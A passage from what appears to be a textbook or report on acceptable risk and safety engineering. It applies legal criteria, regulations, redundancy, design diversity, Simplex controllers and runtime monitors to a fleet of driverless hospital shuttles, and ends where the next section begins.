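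The British criterion goes back to the 1949 case *Edwards v National Coal Board*. Part of an underground roadway had collapsed and killed a miner named Edwards. The Coal Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every roadway in its mines. The Court of Appeal answered that the Board had to shore up only the roadways that needed it. Under the court's definition of "reasonably practicable", an employer has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave out a precaution only after showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

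Suppose better scanners would cost 100,000 euros a year for the whole fleet and would halve the number of serious injuries. If the fleet seriously injures one person a year, the scanners would prevent one injury every two years, at 200,000 euros each. If it injures one person every 20 years, they would prevent one injury every 40 years, at 4 million euros each. If society values preventing a serious injury at 250,000 euros, the operator must buy the scanners in the first case. In the second case, they cost 16 times the value of the injuries they prevent, which is probably gross disproportion, though the court gave no figure.

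An operator can use this criterion to decide when to stop adding precautions, but it doesn't limit how dangerous the result may be. A very dangerous machine would pass if nobody could afford to improve it. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, therefore adds fixed limits. It normally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable whatever the benefits. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the employer must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

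German railway engineers set a fixed limit differently, starting from the death rate of the age group least likely to die. Their rule puts that rate at 2 in 10,000 a year and lets any one technical system add at most a twentieth of it, or 1 in 100,000. French railway engineers compare the overall safety of a new system with that of an equivalent one already in service, so a new train may have slightly worse doors if its brakes are better. This method requires an existing system for comparison, which driverless shuttles on hospital campuses hardly have.

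### The shuttles' limit

The shuttles replace human-driven minibuses. Suppose the minibus drivers cause 0.002 serious injuries per vehicle per year, or one every 500 vehicle-years. The operator requires the shuttles to cause at most half as many, so the limit is 0.001 serious injuries per shuttle per year. For all fifty shuttles, that is 0.05 a year, or one serious injury every 20 years.

The fleet far exceeds this limit. Missed pedestrians alone account for 0.02 serious injuries per shuttle per year, twenty times the limit. The limit covers all accidents together, and the bus queue and the faulty update add another 0.006 per shuttle. Even if the shuttles never missed a pedestrian, the total would be six times the limit.

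A margin makes sense because the estimates are uncertain, but whether the operator should demand half the human drivers' rate or a tenth of it is a value judgement. The rate for human drivers is uncertain too. If the hospital ran fifty minibuses for ten years and recorded one serious injury, its best estimate would be 0.002 serious injuries per minibus per year, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.00005 to 0.011.

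Total injuries can also rise even when every vehicle meets a per-vehicle limit. If the hospital had only twenty minibuses, their drivers would have caused 0.04 serious injuries a year. Fifty shuttles that just meet the limit would cause 0.05, even though each vehicle was half as dangerous. The hospital might reasonably accept this increase in exchange for much more transport, but it should make that choice knowingly.

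### Starr's inference from behaviour

Using human drivers as the benchmark assumes that people accept the harm those drivers cause. In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr based a method on this kind of assumption. He supposed that accident records show which risks a society has accepted in return for which benefits, and that these preferences last long enough to guide decisions about new technology.

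In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) quote and then test Starr's three conclusions. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. People seemed to judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease. The acceptable risk also seemed to rise roughly with the third power of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

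Otway and Cohen used Starr's own data and could not reproduce most of his results. Part of the evidence that acceptable risk rises with the third power of benefit came from miners, whose accident rates rose steeply with their wages. But miners would earn something even if mining were safe. After Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as pay for the work itself, risk rose roughly in proportion to the remaining wage. Across voluntary activities, the best fit was a power of 1.8, and across involuntary ones it was about 6. By these figures, doubling the benefit would justify about 3.5 times the risk for voluntary activities and about 64 times the risk for involuntary ones.

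The sixth-power relationship is based on three data points, for cars, airliners and electricity. Starr also plotted natural hazards, but he assigned them no benefit and placed the point arbitrarily. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, whereas Otway and Cohen show that another reasonable method gives about $100. With so few points, moving one that far changes the whole curve. The curves for voluntary and involuntary risks also cross, so the ratio between them cannot be a constant 1,000.

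Starr's original papers had plenty of caveats, but other people turned the results into something like laws. Otway and Cohen agree that it matters whether people can control or avoid a risk. The hospital therefore has some reason to be stricter about risks to pedestrians than to passengers, who can decide not to ride, but it has no number for how much stricter to be.

A more basic problem with inferring acceptance from accident statistics is that they record actual risks, while people act on the risks they perceive, often with poor information. A patient who crosses the minibus lane every morning to reach the clinic has probably never heard of the 0.002 figure and has no other way to get there, so it would be odd to say the patient accepts the risk.

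### Accepting options rather than risks

Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, argued that people, strictly speaking, accept options rather than risks, and that options come with benefits, costs and alternatives as well as risks. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, gives the example of driving. Someone may take the extra risk of overtaking a slow car to arrive sooner, but also put off a trip home until well after the bars close because the delay matters little, so no single level of risk explains both choices.

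If this is right, a fixed limit on individual risk is the wrong kind of rule. Fischhoff considers a limit of one in a million for people living at the boundary of a plant. It treats a middle-aged worker who chose to live there for the cheap housing and short commute the same as a child whose parents could not afford to move away when the plant arrived. But Fischhoff also sees why people want such limits. They give designers a clear target and let a regulator's technical staff check compliance without reopening the political argument each time.

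Fischhoff's criterion is that a technology's benefits should outweigh its risks for every member of society. This is much stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which adds up everyone's gains and losses. A technology can pass many such analyses if the winners *could* compensate the losers, even if they never do.

In the earlier calculation that treated patients with walking aids separately, they made up one encounter in ten but 93 percent of the people hit. If that share stays the same when the fleet meets its limit, these patients suffer about 0.047 of the 0.05 serious injuries a year. Suppose fifty human-driven minibuses had caused 0.1 serious injuries a year, with 30 percent of them, or 0.03, to these patients. Switching to shuttles would then halve the total but raise injuries to the frailest people on the campus by more than half.

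Fixed individual limits seem more useful here than Fischhoff suggests. If 500 patients with walking aids and 20,000 other people use the campus regularly, the average person's risk of serious injury is about 1 in 400,000 a year, but the risk is about 1 in 11,000 for each of the patients and about 1 in 6 million for everyone else. Applying an individual limit would at least reveal this difference. The hospital could also apply the operator's rule to these patients as a group, and limit their serious injuries to half the previous 0.03 a year.

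Taken literally, Fischhoff's criterion would let anyone who gains nothing from a technology veto it, and it is hard to think of a road vehicle that would pass. Fischhoff describes the criterion as the core of a workable compromise, not an absolute rule, and concedes that nobody can interview every citizen about every technology. At most, one can get general guidance on the trade-offs that most people would accept if they understood them. A technology that failed the test would then carry an extra burden of proof. That seems a sensible way to use the criterion, and it would require the operator to explain what patients with walking aids get in return.

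### What driving law asks for

Lawmakers have mostly settled on the comparison with human drivers. Nolte and colleagues examined UN, EU, German and UK rules to see whether each set requires absolute safety or only a tolerable level of risk.

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane by themselves but can prompt a driver to take over, while EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers vehicles that need no driver. Both define *unreasonable risk* as an overall level of risk higher than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle, though neither defines safety or risk. Both also refer to residual risk. The UN rules require a car to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, which implies that others will happen.

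Nolte and colleagues call these two texts clear enough for engineers, but with some weaknesses. Neither specifies which harms count, so it is unclear how a manufacturer should handle anything beyond accident totals. The UN text also does not tie the comparison to the system's operational design domain. That could matter a great deal. A system that works only on motorways will look good against drivers in general simply because motorways are the safest roads.

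The EU has since begun to open its market. Since 2022, the scheme for driverless vehicles has let manufacturers register at most 1,500 of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards lifting the cap, starting with cars that park themselves. Surprisingly, it also requires a self-parking car to avoid *all* collisions with people or obstacles in its path in the direction of driving, including those that cut in or cross.

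No moving vehicle can strictly meet that demand, because someone can always step out closer than its stopping distance. A car with the shuttles' brakes and reaction time could stop for a person two metres ahead only if it were travelling below about 9 km/h, and the regulation allows up to 30 km/h. Taken literally, the demand requires certainty, though approval authorities will presumably read it together with the tests that go with it.

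The German ordinance on driverless vehicles sets three different limits on risk. Nolte and colleagues found that one passage forbids operation that endangers life and limb, and another has the authorities revoke a permit if such hazards "cannot be ruled out". Elsewhere the ordinance forbids only significant danger beyond the general risk typical of local traffic, while an annex requires test cases showing that the vehicle is safer than human drivers. Nolte and colleagues point out that the strictest passages, taken literally, would prohibit driverless vehicles altogether, and they expect that it may take court cases to settle the matter.

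German courts may have less difficulty deciding how much risk is tolerable. In a 1978 ruling on the nuclear reactor at Kalkar, the Federal Constitutional Court held that requiring rules to exclude every danger with absolute certainty would misjudge the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost any official approval of technology. Citizens had to bear the risks that lay beyond the threshold of "practical reason". A court could read the ordinance the same way, but a manufacturer has to design the vehicle before knowing whether it will.

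### The new global rules

Regulation 157 was up for amendment in June 2026, according to the Council of the EU, but the UN's vehicle forum made a bigger change on 24 June, when it adopted a separate regulation for fully driverless vehicles. Manufacturers will need a safety case and a safety management system to show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Countries will share one method for validating the vehicles (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

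A notice from the United Nations (2026) lists the text as draft Regulation 185, received on 28 July. It will count as adopted unless enough countries object within six months, so it could take effect in early 2027. The general standard is again that the vehicle must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

### Careful and competent drivers in Britain

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has the most openly relative wording that Nolte and colleagues found. A vehicle travels safely if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard", and legally if its risk of breaking traffic law is acceptably low. Ministers must define the standard in a set of principles. Under Section 2 of the Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), these principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads safer than they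 would otherwise be.

The government published ten draft principles in June 2026 in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). They include adapting to the weather, interacting safely with emergency services, and avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users. The hospital's patients with walking aids would be one such group. The consultation ran until 9 September, and BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expected the final version to go before Parliament in 2027.

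The draft requires driving equivalent to that of a careful and competent driver, not better. This is a higher standard than average human driving, because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is considering a similar test for lane-keeping systems, has in mind someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence still thought the standard too low for machines. The government replied that nobody had defined a higher one, and that going beyond the international rules would delay vehicles that might save lives.

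It also declined to set a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target. A fair benchmark is hard to find because risk varies between types of road and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions. The figures would also arrive only after the decision to allow the vehicle on the road. The hospital has the same difficulty, since its fleet would have to run for 60 years without a serious injury to confirm a limit of 0.001 at 95 percent confidence.

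The government would have examiners look at behaviour instead. It expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as those drivers, but this does not follow. A shuttle that fails to detect 1 pedestrian in 100,000 has twenty times the failure rate the hospital allows, yet it would have a 99 percent chance of dealing with 1,000 pedestrians in front of an examiner without a mistake. Examiners can judge a human learner in under an hour because they know roughly how someone who drives well in one street will drive in the next, but nobody knows this about software that may fail to recognise a drip stand.

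A numerical limit is useful even if nobody can confirm for decades that a system meets it, because engineers can design to it and calculate how far their designs fall short. The draft principles would be more convincing if they included one alongside the behavioural tests.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a risk rule that is not specific to driving. The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online text of the rule as of July 2026, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, adopt measures against them, and keep doing so throughout the system's life. Providers must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance. The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be "judged to be acceptable".

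Asking for both improves on checking hazards one at a time, but the article sets no level of acceptable risk and does not specify whose judgement counts. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought the Commission's original draft was unworkable for similar reasons. They wanted the text to take reasonableness and cost into account, and they wanted more guidance from regulators and more say for the people affected.

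They got part of this. Providers now have to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", and the article concerns only risks that they can reasonably deal with through design or information. The article still does not mention cost. The British rule would allow an operator to refuse scanners that cost 4 million euros per injury prevented, but a literal reading of Article 9 might require a provider to fit them because they are technically feasible. Regulators will probably interpret "acceptable" to include cost, but the text does not require them to.

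None of this applies yet. High-risk systems were due to comply from August 2026, but the standards and the national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as software that decides which emergency patients a hospital sees first, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

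The Act exempts road vehicles, including the shuttles, from most of its provisions, Article 9 among them. The European Commission's *Article 109* only requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account" when it writes approval rules for vehicles with AI safety components. The hospital's triage software could therefore need an acceptable residual risk under the AI Act, while its shuttles have to match a careful driver under vehicle law.

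### Capability thresholds for AI models

Developers of the most advanced AI models often use a different kind of limit, called a *capability threshold*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks built around these thresholds. A developer describes a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. The developer commits to strengthening safeguards before releasing any model that has the ability or might have it, or to not releasing that model.

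Electric bicycles have a threshold of this sort. In the EU, a bicycle whose motor keeps helping above 25 km/h counts as a kind of moped and needs approval as one. An inspector can check this in minutes without any injury statistics. But the people who set such a limit can draw on long experience of how crashes at different speeds hurt people, while AI developers have to choose their thresholds with very little experience of the harms they are worried about.

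Numerical limits are hard to apply to such harms. Suppose a government will tolerate at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model leads to a mass poisoning. Analysts' estimates range from one attempt every ten years to ten a year, and from 0.01 to 1 percentage point for how much the model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. The risk is then between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 per year, or anywhere from a tenth of the limit to 1,000 times the limit. A company that wants to release the model will be tempted to believe the lower figure. The model's capabilities can at least be tested, though imperfectly.

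Capability thresholds leave out most of what determines the risk. The same ability is more dangerous in a model with a billion users than in one with a hundred, and less dangerous behind good safeguards. Several models just below a threshold may together do more harm than one just above it. A threshold also doesn't show how much risk the developer has decided to accept on everyone else's behalf. Under Lowrance's division of labour, that decision isn't a technical one. A numerical limit on risk would at least make it visible, and a legislature could set the limit.

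In 2024 the AI governance researchers Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed that companies first decide how much risk is tolerable, then use that limit to help choose the capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the thresholds for decisions about particular models. This is probably the best available arrangement while risk estimates are so poor. In the poisoning example, with a limit of 1 in 10,000 and an assumed ten attempts a year, a model may raise each attempt's chance of success by no more than 0.001 percentage points. No test could measure an effect that small, so the developer would have to set the threshold at the first sign of useful help, or find safeguards that cut the number of attempts.

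## Choosing precautions

Missed pedestrians account for 0.02 serious injuries per shuttle per year, while the operator's limit for all accidents combined is 0.001. The engineers need precautions that reduce these injuries at least twentyfold, and they must decide which kinds to try first.

### Design first, warnings last

Guide 51 (ISO/IEC, 2014) ranks three kinds of precautions. Engineers first look for an *inherently safe design*, which removes or reduces a hazard. If that is not enough, they add guards and protective devices. Last, they provide information for users, such as manuals and warning signs.

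Suppose the shuttle lane runs past a bus stop. The hospital could move the lane to the other side of the building, put a barrier between the lane and the queue, or paint a warning on the ground. Moving the lane is the most reliable option because the shuttle would no longer pass the queue. A barrier is less reliable because somebody may leave a gate open, and a painted warning works only if people read it and act on it. ISO/IEC ranks precautions in this order because experience shows that even good guards fail or get bypassed, and users may not follow instructions.

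Instructions and warnings are an especially weak precaution when nobody is operating the machine. A driver can follow a car manual's instruction to slow down on ice, but a shuttle has no driver. Pedestrians never see the manual, and some patients are too confused to follow a sign. Technicians and control centre staff can still use instructions, but the control centre staff have fifty shuttles to watch. The vehicle therefore has to do by itself most of what a driver would have learned to do from a manual.

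### Precautions that a calculation would reject

Hansson lists four principles that engineers in many fields use, including inherently safe design. Another is the *safety factor*. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice the largest load its designers expect. *Negative feedback* makes a machine shut itself down when something fails. For example, a train stops if its driver falls asleep and lets go of the handle. The fourth is *multiple independent barriers*, where a later barrier is still intact if an earlier one fails.

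A safety factor protects against causes that nobody has listed. The shuttle needs 5.6 metres to stop from 5 metres per second. With a safety factor of 2, it would start braking at 11.2 metres, and would still stop in time if the brakes slowed it by only 1.4 metres per second every second instead of 4. The reason could be wet leaves, worn brake pads or a mistake in the engineers' arithmetic. (On ice, where it needs 15 metres, it would still be too late.)

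Hansson argues that engineers should sometimes take precautions that a risk calculation does not justify. The *Titanic* had lifeboats for only about half the people on board because its owners believed it was unsinkable. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for a new unsinkable ship. An analysis shows that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved, money that could save far more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis could be wrong and the result would then be disastrous.

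The possibility that a risk analysis is wrong can greatly change the estimated value of a precaution. Suppose, hypothetically, that lifeboats for 1,000 people cost 10 million dollars and the ship has a 1 in 100,000 chance of sinking during its lifetime. The lifeboats then cost a billion dollars per expected life saved. If there is a 1 percent chance that the analysts missed something and the ship really has a 1 in 10 chance of sinking, the cost falls to about 10 million dollars per expected life saved. If the chance of such an error is 0.01 percent, the cost is about 500 million dollars.

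The argument could justify adding precautions indefinitely, since any calculation might be wrong. It seems strongest for precautions that work regardless of how the earlier ones failed. Lifeboats help whether the ship hits an iceberg or catches fire. A soft bumper that cuts the shuttle's motor on contact helps whether the software overlooked a drip stand or mud covered the lens. Another camera connected to the same software would not help if the software overlooked the drip stand.

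### A second sensor and a lower speed

The engineers' first idea is a second sensor, a thermal camera with its own computer, which can stop the shuttle when the existing system misses someone. Suppose it fails in 1 out of 100 such cases. If its failures have nothing to do with those of the existing system, serious injuries fall to

0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002

per shuttle per year, a fifth of the limit.

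But some causes defeat both systems. Heavy fog can blind both, and a patient who steps out from behind a parked van is hidden from every sensor on the shuttle. Suppose that 10 percent of the existing system's misses have a cause like this. The thermal camera then fails in all of those cases and in 1 percent of the rest:

0.02 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.00218

This is eleven times the first estimate and more than twice the limit. A better thermal camera would hardly help, since even one that failed only from the shared causes would leave the figure at 0.002. To meet the limit with the second sensor alone, the engineers would have to reduce the shared causes to about 4 percent of misses.

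Halving the shuttles' speed works better because it makes a collision milder whatever caused it. A shuttle at half speed has a quarter of the kinetic energy, and the engineers assume that the chance of serious injury per collision also falls to a quarter. The result is 0.000545, which is below the limit. The slower shuttle would also avoid some collisions because it needs 2 metres to stop instead of 5.6, but the calculation ignores this benefit.

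| Precautions | Serious injuries per shuttle per year from missed pedestrians |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
| Half speed only | 0.005 |
| Second sensor, if independent | 0.0002 |
| Second sensor, with 10% shared causes | 0.00218 |
| Second sensor, with 10% shared causes, and half speed | 0.000545 |

The limit also has to cover the bus-queue accident, at 0.005 per shuttle, and the faulty update, at 0.001. If moving the lane prevents 99 percent of bus-queue accidents, the first figure falls to 0.00005. If the operator updates five shuttles at a time and waits for problems to show, a faulty update might injure five people instead of fifty, and the second figure falls to 0.0001. That brings the total to about 0.0007, which leaves little room for error. If shared causes were behind 20 percent of misses rather than 10 percent, missed pedestrians alone would exceed the limit.

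Patients with walking aids would still be injured more often than they should be. If they remain 93 percent of the pedestrians hit, they would suffer about 0.025 serious injuries a year across the fleet, whereas half their previous rate would be 0.015. The hospital may therefore want shuttles to slow to walking pace near the clinics where most of these patients cross.

Tests on real driving software support the worry about shared causes. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, introduced sensor faults into Apollo, Baidu's driving system, which combines cameras with a laser scanner. They ran each scenario with and without the fault to tell which safety violations the fault had caused. Strong light disrupted the cameras and the scanner together and led to more violations. In tests with a real vehicle,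 the team reproduced over 60 percent of the violations it had found in simulation.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts sensor faults by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues warn that adding sensors may not be enough when the same conditions degrade several of them. They also published a free toolkit that simulates 94 kinds of fault in cameras, laser scanners and radar. The hospital's engineers could use such a tool to look for conditions that degrade several sensors at once, before anyone gets hurt.

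### Programs that make the same mistakes

Running the same software on separate computers does not protect against a mistake in that software. According to *GURU* (2026), the main common-cause concern in nuclear control systems is faults shared by every identical copy of a program, and the established defence is *design diversity*. In *N-version programming*, one form of design diversity, separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If the teams' mistakes are unrelated, two correct programs will nearly always outvote a faulty one.

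Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether programmers working separately make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to independently write the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

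Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of these. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that there would have been only about 127 such inputs if the failures had been independent. Some of the students had made the same error in reasoning. For example, four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can give wrong answers when a computer rounds the numbers. The shared faults that the researchers analysed first all involved programs from both universities, so one university's teaching was not to blame.

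Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected. They called the student programmers' methods a "casual programming process" and said that the task was too small and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software. In a later study of their own, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

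In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the later study had counted identical faults, but programs with different faults can also fail on the same input. They also pointed to a NASA-led experiment, with 20 programs from four universities, that had confirmed their result. One of the critics had taken part in it. The reply is convincing on the main point, although the critics were right that small student programs cannot show how large professional ones would behave, a limit Knight and Leveson had acknowledged from the start.

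They had also never said that voting was useless. When three of their programs voted, the average failure rate fell from about 700 to about 40 per million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, at the same individual rates, the average would have fallen to about 1 per million. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the risk by a factor of nearly 40.

AI has made extra versions easier to produce, so researchers have returned to the question. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment using AI coding agents from several companies, which wrote in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests.

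| | Students, 1986 | AI coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which at least two failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected number if independent | About 127 | 115 |
| Failures per million inputs, one program | About 700 | 387 |
| Failures per million inputs, three voting | About 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs were better on average, but voting helped them less. Many of them made the same geometric mistake, drawing a circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different company's agent or another programming language often made no difference. Voting reduced failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues present as strong evidence that it is useful, but a single bad program caused more than half of all the failures. Without that program, the average for one program would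 be about 173, so voting helped mostly by outvoting it and did much less to correct mistakes that many of the programs shared.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88 to 91 percent, which is 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, the figure was below 30 percent.

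A second program from a different supplier is probably worth having for the shuttles, but the engineers should look for what the two programs have in common rather than multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both will fail. If both suppliers worked from a specification that omits drip stands, or trained their software on pictures of healthy adults, both programs may fail to detect the same patient.

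### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers can also back up the driving software with a much simpler controller. In the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha proposed, a complex controller drives while the simple one stands by. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a monitor that selects which one drives. The complex controller performs better but comes with no guarantee. Engineers can prove properties of the simple one because it does so little.

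The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent the accident. At half speed, a shuttle needs 2 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the shuttle travels 25 centimetres between checks, so the simple controller has to take over when about 2.3 metres of clear road remain.

Sha and others have extended the idea from steering and braking to detecting obstacles. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe a safety layer that finds obstacles in laser scanner data by a classical method, with no machine learning. It provably detects any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least

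y = kx + b

where k and b depend on the scanner and the method. Suppose that for the shuttle k is 0.04 and b is 0.1 metres. The layer then reliably detects a person lying in the road, about 25 centimetres high, at up to 3.75 metres. A shuttle can stop within that distance if it is travelling below about 14 km/h. At its original 18 km/h the guarantee would not cover this person, but at 9 km/h it does.

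The guarantee covers only whether something is there, not what it is or where it will go next, so the layer would not predict that a patient on the kerb is about to cross. If the complex software uses the same scanner, mud on the lens can cause both layers to fail.

In the original version, the safety layer could only order a full stop, which can make a vehicle very hesitant. In Bansal and colleagues' version, the layer first sends the complex software the limits its plan must stay within and requests a new plan. The layer stops the vehicle only if the new plan also breaks those limits. A shuttle whose software had missed a fallen branch might then steer round it instead of waiting behind it for help.

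Small-scale tests are encouraging, though they are much simpler than running fifty shuttles among patients. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) used a Simplex design for a mobile robot that had to follow a path. The design kept the robot safe when they introduced faults and when a controller that had learned by imitation was driving. The complex controller can only have as much freedom as the simple one can provably recover from, so they gave the robot several simple controllers and switched between them to suit the situation.

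### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

A simple controller can take over only if something notices that it should. This is difficult when the software overlooks a person, because the rest of the system receives no sign that anything is wrong. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three things that a monitor can look for:

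| What the monitor checks | Example on the campus |
|---|---|
| Whether the vehicle is inside its operational design domain | It has started to snow, and the shuttles are not designed for snow |
| Whether the input resembles the training data | A carnival procession crosses the road |
| Whether the model is likely to be wrong about this input | An ordinary-looking patient in a grey coat stands in front of a grey wall |

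The first check is the easiest to specify because a shuttle can measure temperature, rain, wheel slip and its own position, and compare them with fixed limits. But the limits engineers set for the vehicle may not match the conditions its software can handle. For example, low sun on a clear winter afternoon may be well within those limits and still dazzle the shuttle's cameras.

Dario and colleagues stress that unfamiliar inputs are different from errors, although people often treat them as a sign of error. The software may handle the carnival procession well but miss the patient in the grey coat, even though it has seen thousands of grey coats. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs would then stop the shuttle for the procession and let it drive on towards the patient.

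Other researchers try to predict the errors directly. *TRIM* (2026) introduces a monitor that tracks the internal activity of an object detector over several successive scans and warns when the detector has probably missed something. On a public set of driving data, the monitor separated failures from successes better than a similar one that used a single scan at a time. Catching more misses also means more false alarms, so the results show how many false alarms occur at a range of settings.

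Alarms can also be too slow. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes a monitor that compares where the software predicted other road users would go with where they went. To give fewer false alarms, the monitor has to collect more evidence before it warns, so the warning comes later. Even at half speed, a shuttle covers 2.5 metres in each second of delay.

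### When stopping creates a hazard

False alarms can injure people even if all they do is make a shuttle stop. Suppose a monitor catches nine out of ten of the remaining misses but raises three false alarms a day on each shuttle, or about 1,100 a year. If the shuttle brakes hard each time, and one hard stop in 100,000 seriously injures a standing passenger, the false alarms cause 0.011 serious injuries per shuttle per year. With the other precautions in place, missed pedestrians cause 0.000545, so the monitor would prevent about 0.0005 serious injuries and cause more than twenty times as many.

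The engineers could have the shuttle slow down gently instead, but the monitor would be worthwhile only if fewer than about one in 2 million false alarms injured someone. Under Guide 51, a precaution against one risk should not create another that is intolerable.

Stopping can also harm people outside the shuttle. Fifty shuttles with 1,100 false alarms each would stop 55,000 times a year. If 2 percent of the stops block the emergency entrance for a minute each, the entrance is blocked for about 18 hours a year, and about two of the 1,000 ambulances carrying critically ill patients find it blocked. Ordinary breakdowns lasting ten minutes each, at a rate of one per 1,000 hours, would delay such an ambulance only about once in 15 years.

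Whether stopping is a safe state depends on the system. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway that used two programs to control signals in the Gothenburg area. If the programs disagreed, the signals turned red and the trains waited. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps, and if they disagreed, the system disconnected itself. An airliner cannot stop in flight, so the crew had backup procedures for flying on and landing.

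A shuttle, like a train, can usually stop safely when something fails, but it must not block the emergency entrance. The engineers could forbid shuttles to enter that stretch of road until the exit is clear, the same rule drivers follow at a box junction. A shuttle that loses its network connection could also use its simple controller to drive at walking pace to the next lay-by. For this to work, the engineers must ensure in advance that the brakes, the steering and at least one sensor would survive the failure.

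Moving can also be the wrong choice, as when a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. A shuttle that may have hit someone should stay where it is, even in front of the emergency entrance, until a person has looked underneath. The operator therefore needs more than one safe state, and a rule for choosing between them that works even when the shuttle cannot determine what has happened.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

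The older safety standards contain little guidance on learned components, but newer documents are starting to provide it. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles. It adapts the approaches of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that learn from data and extends safety work to collecting and checking that data. It is a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement than a full international standard, and ISO reviews such documents after three years.

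ISO and IEC published a more general technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in January 2024. It sorts AI technology into three groups by how far engineers can assess it with existing safety standards. They can treat the first group like other software. The second needs additional methods, and no sufficient methods are known yet for the third. The shuttles' pedestrian recognition probably belongs in the second group at best. A technical report contains no requirements, so the committee began work on a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would contain them.

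IEC Guide 127, the new guide for people and machines that share a space, covers more than AI. It keeps the three steps of Guide 51 and adds mainly to the second, protective devices. Under *collaborative safety*, as the guide calls it, people, machines and their surroundings all contribute to the protection. On the campus, frail patients might wear a wristband that signals nearby shuttles to slow down, and a sensor at a blind corner might warn of someone behind a parked van. The corner sensor could reduce the risk from causes that defeat every sensor on the shuttle at once.

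The wristband is more doubtful because it works only for people who wear one, and a shuttle that relied on it could be more dangerous to a visitor without one. The engineers should use it to make shuttles more cautious near wearers, but never less cautious near anyone else. The guide mentions vulnerable people, but IEC is still studying how to distinguish between types of user, such as professionals and unskilled people, for the next edition.

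## Planning remedies for when harm occurs

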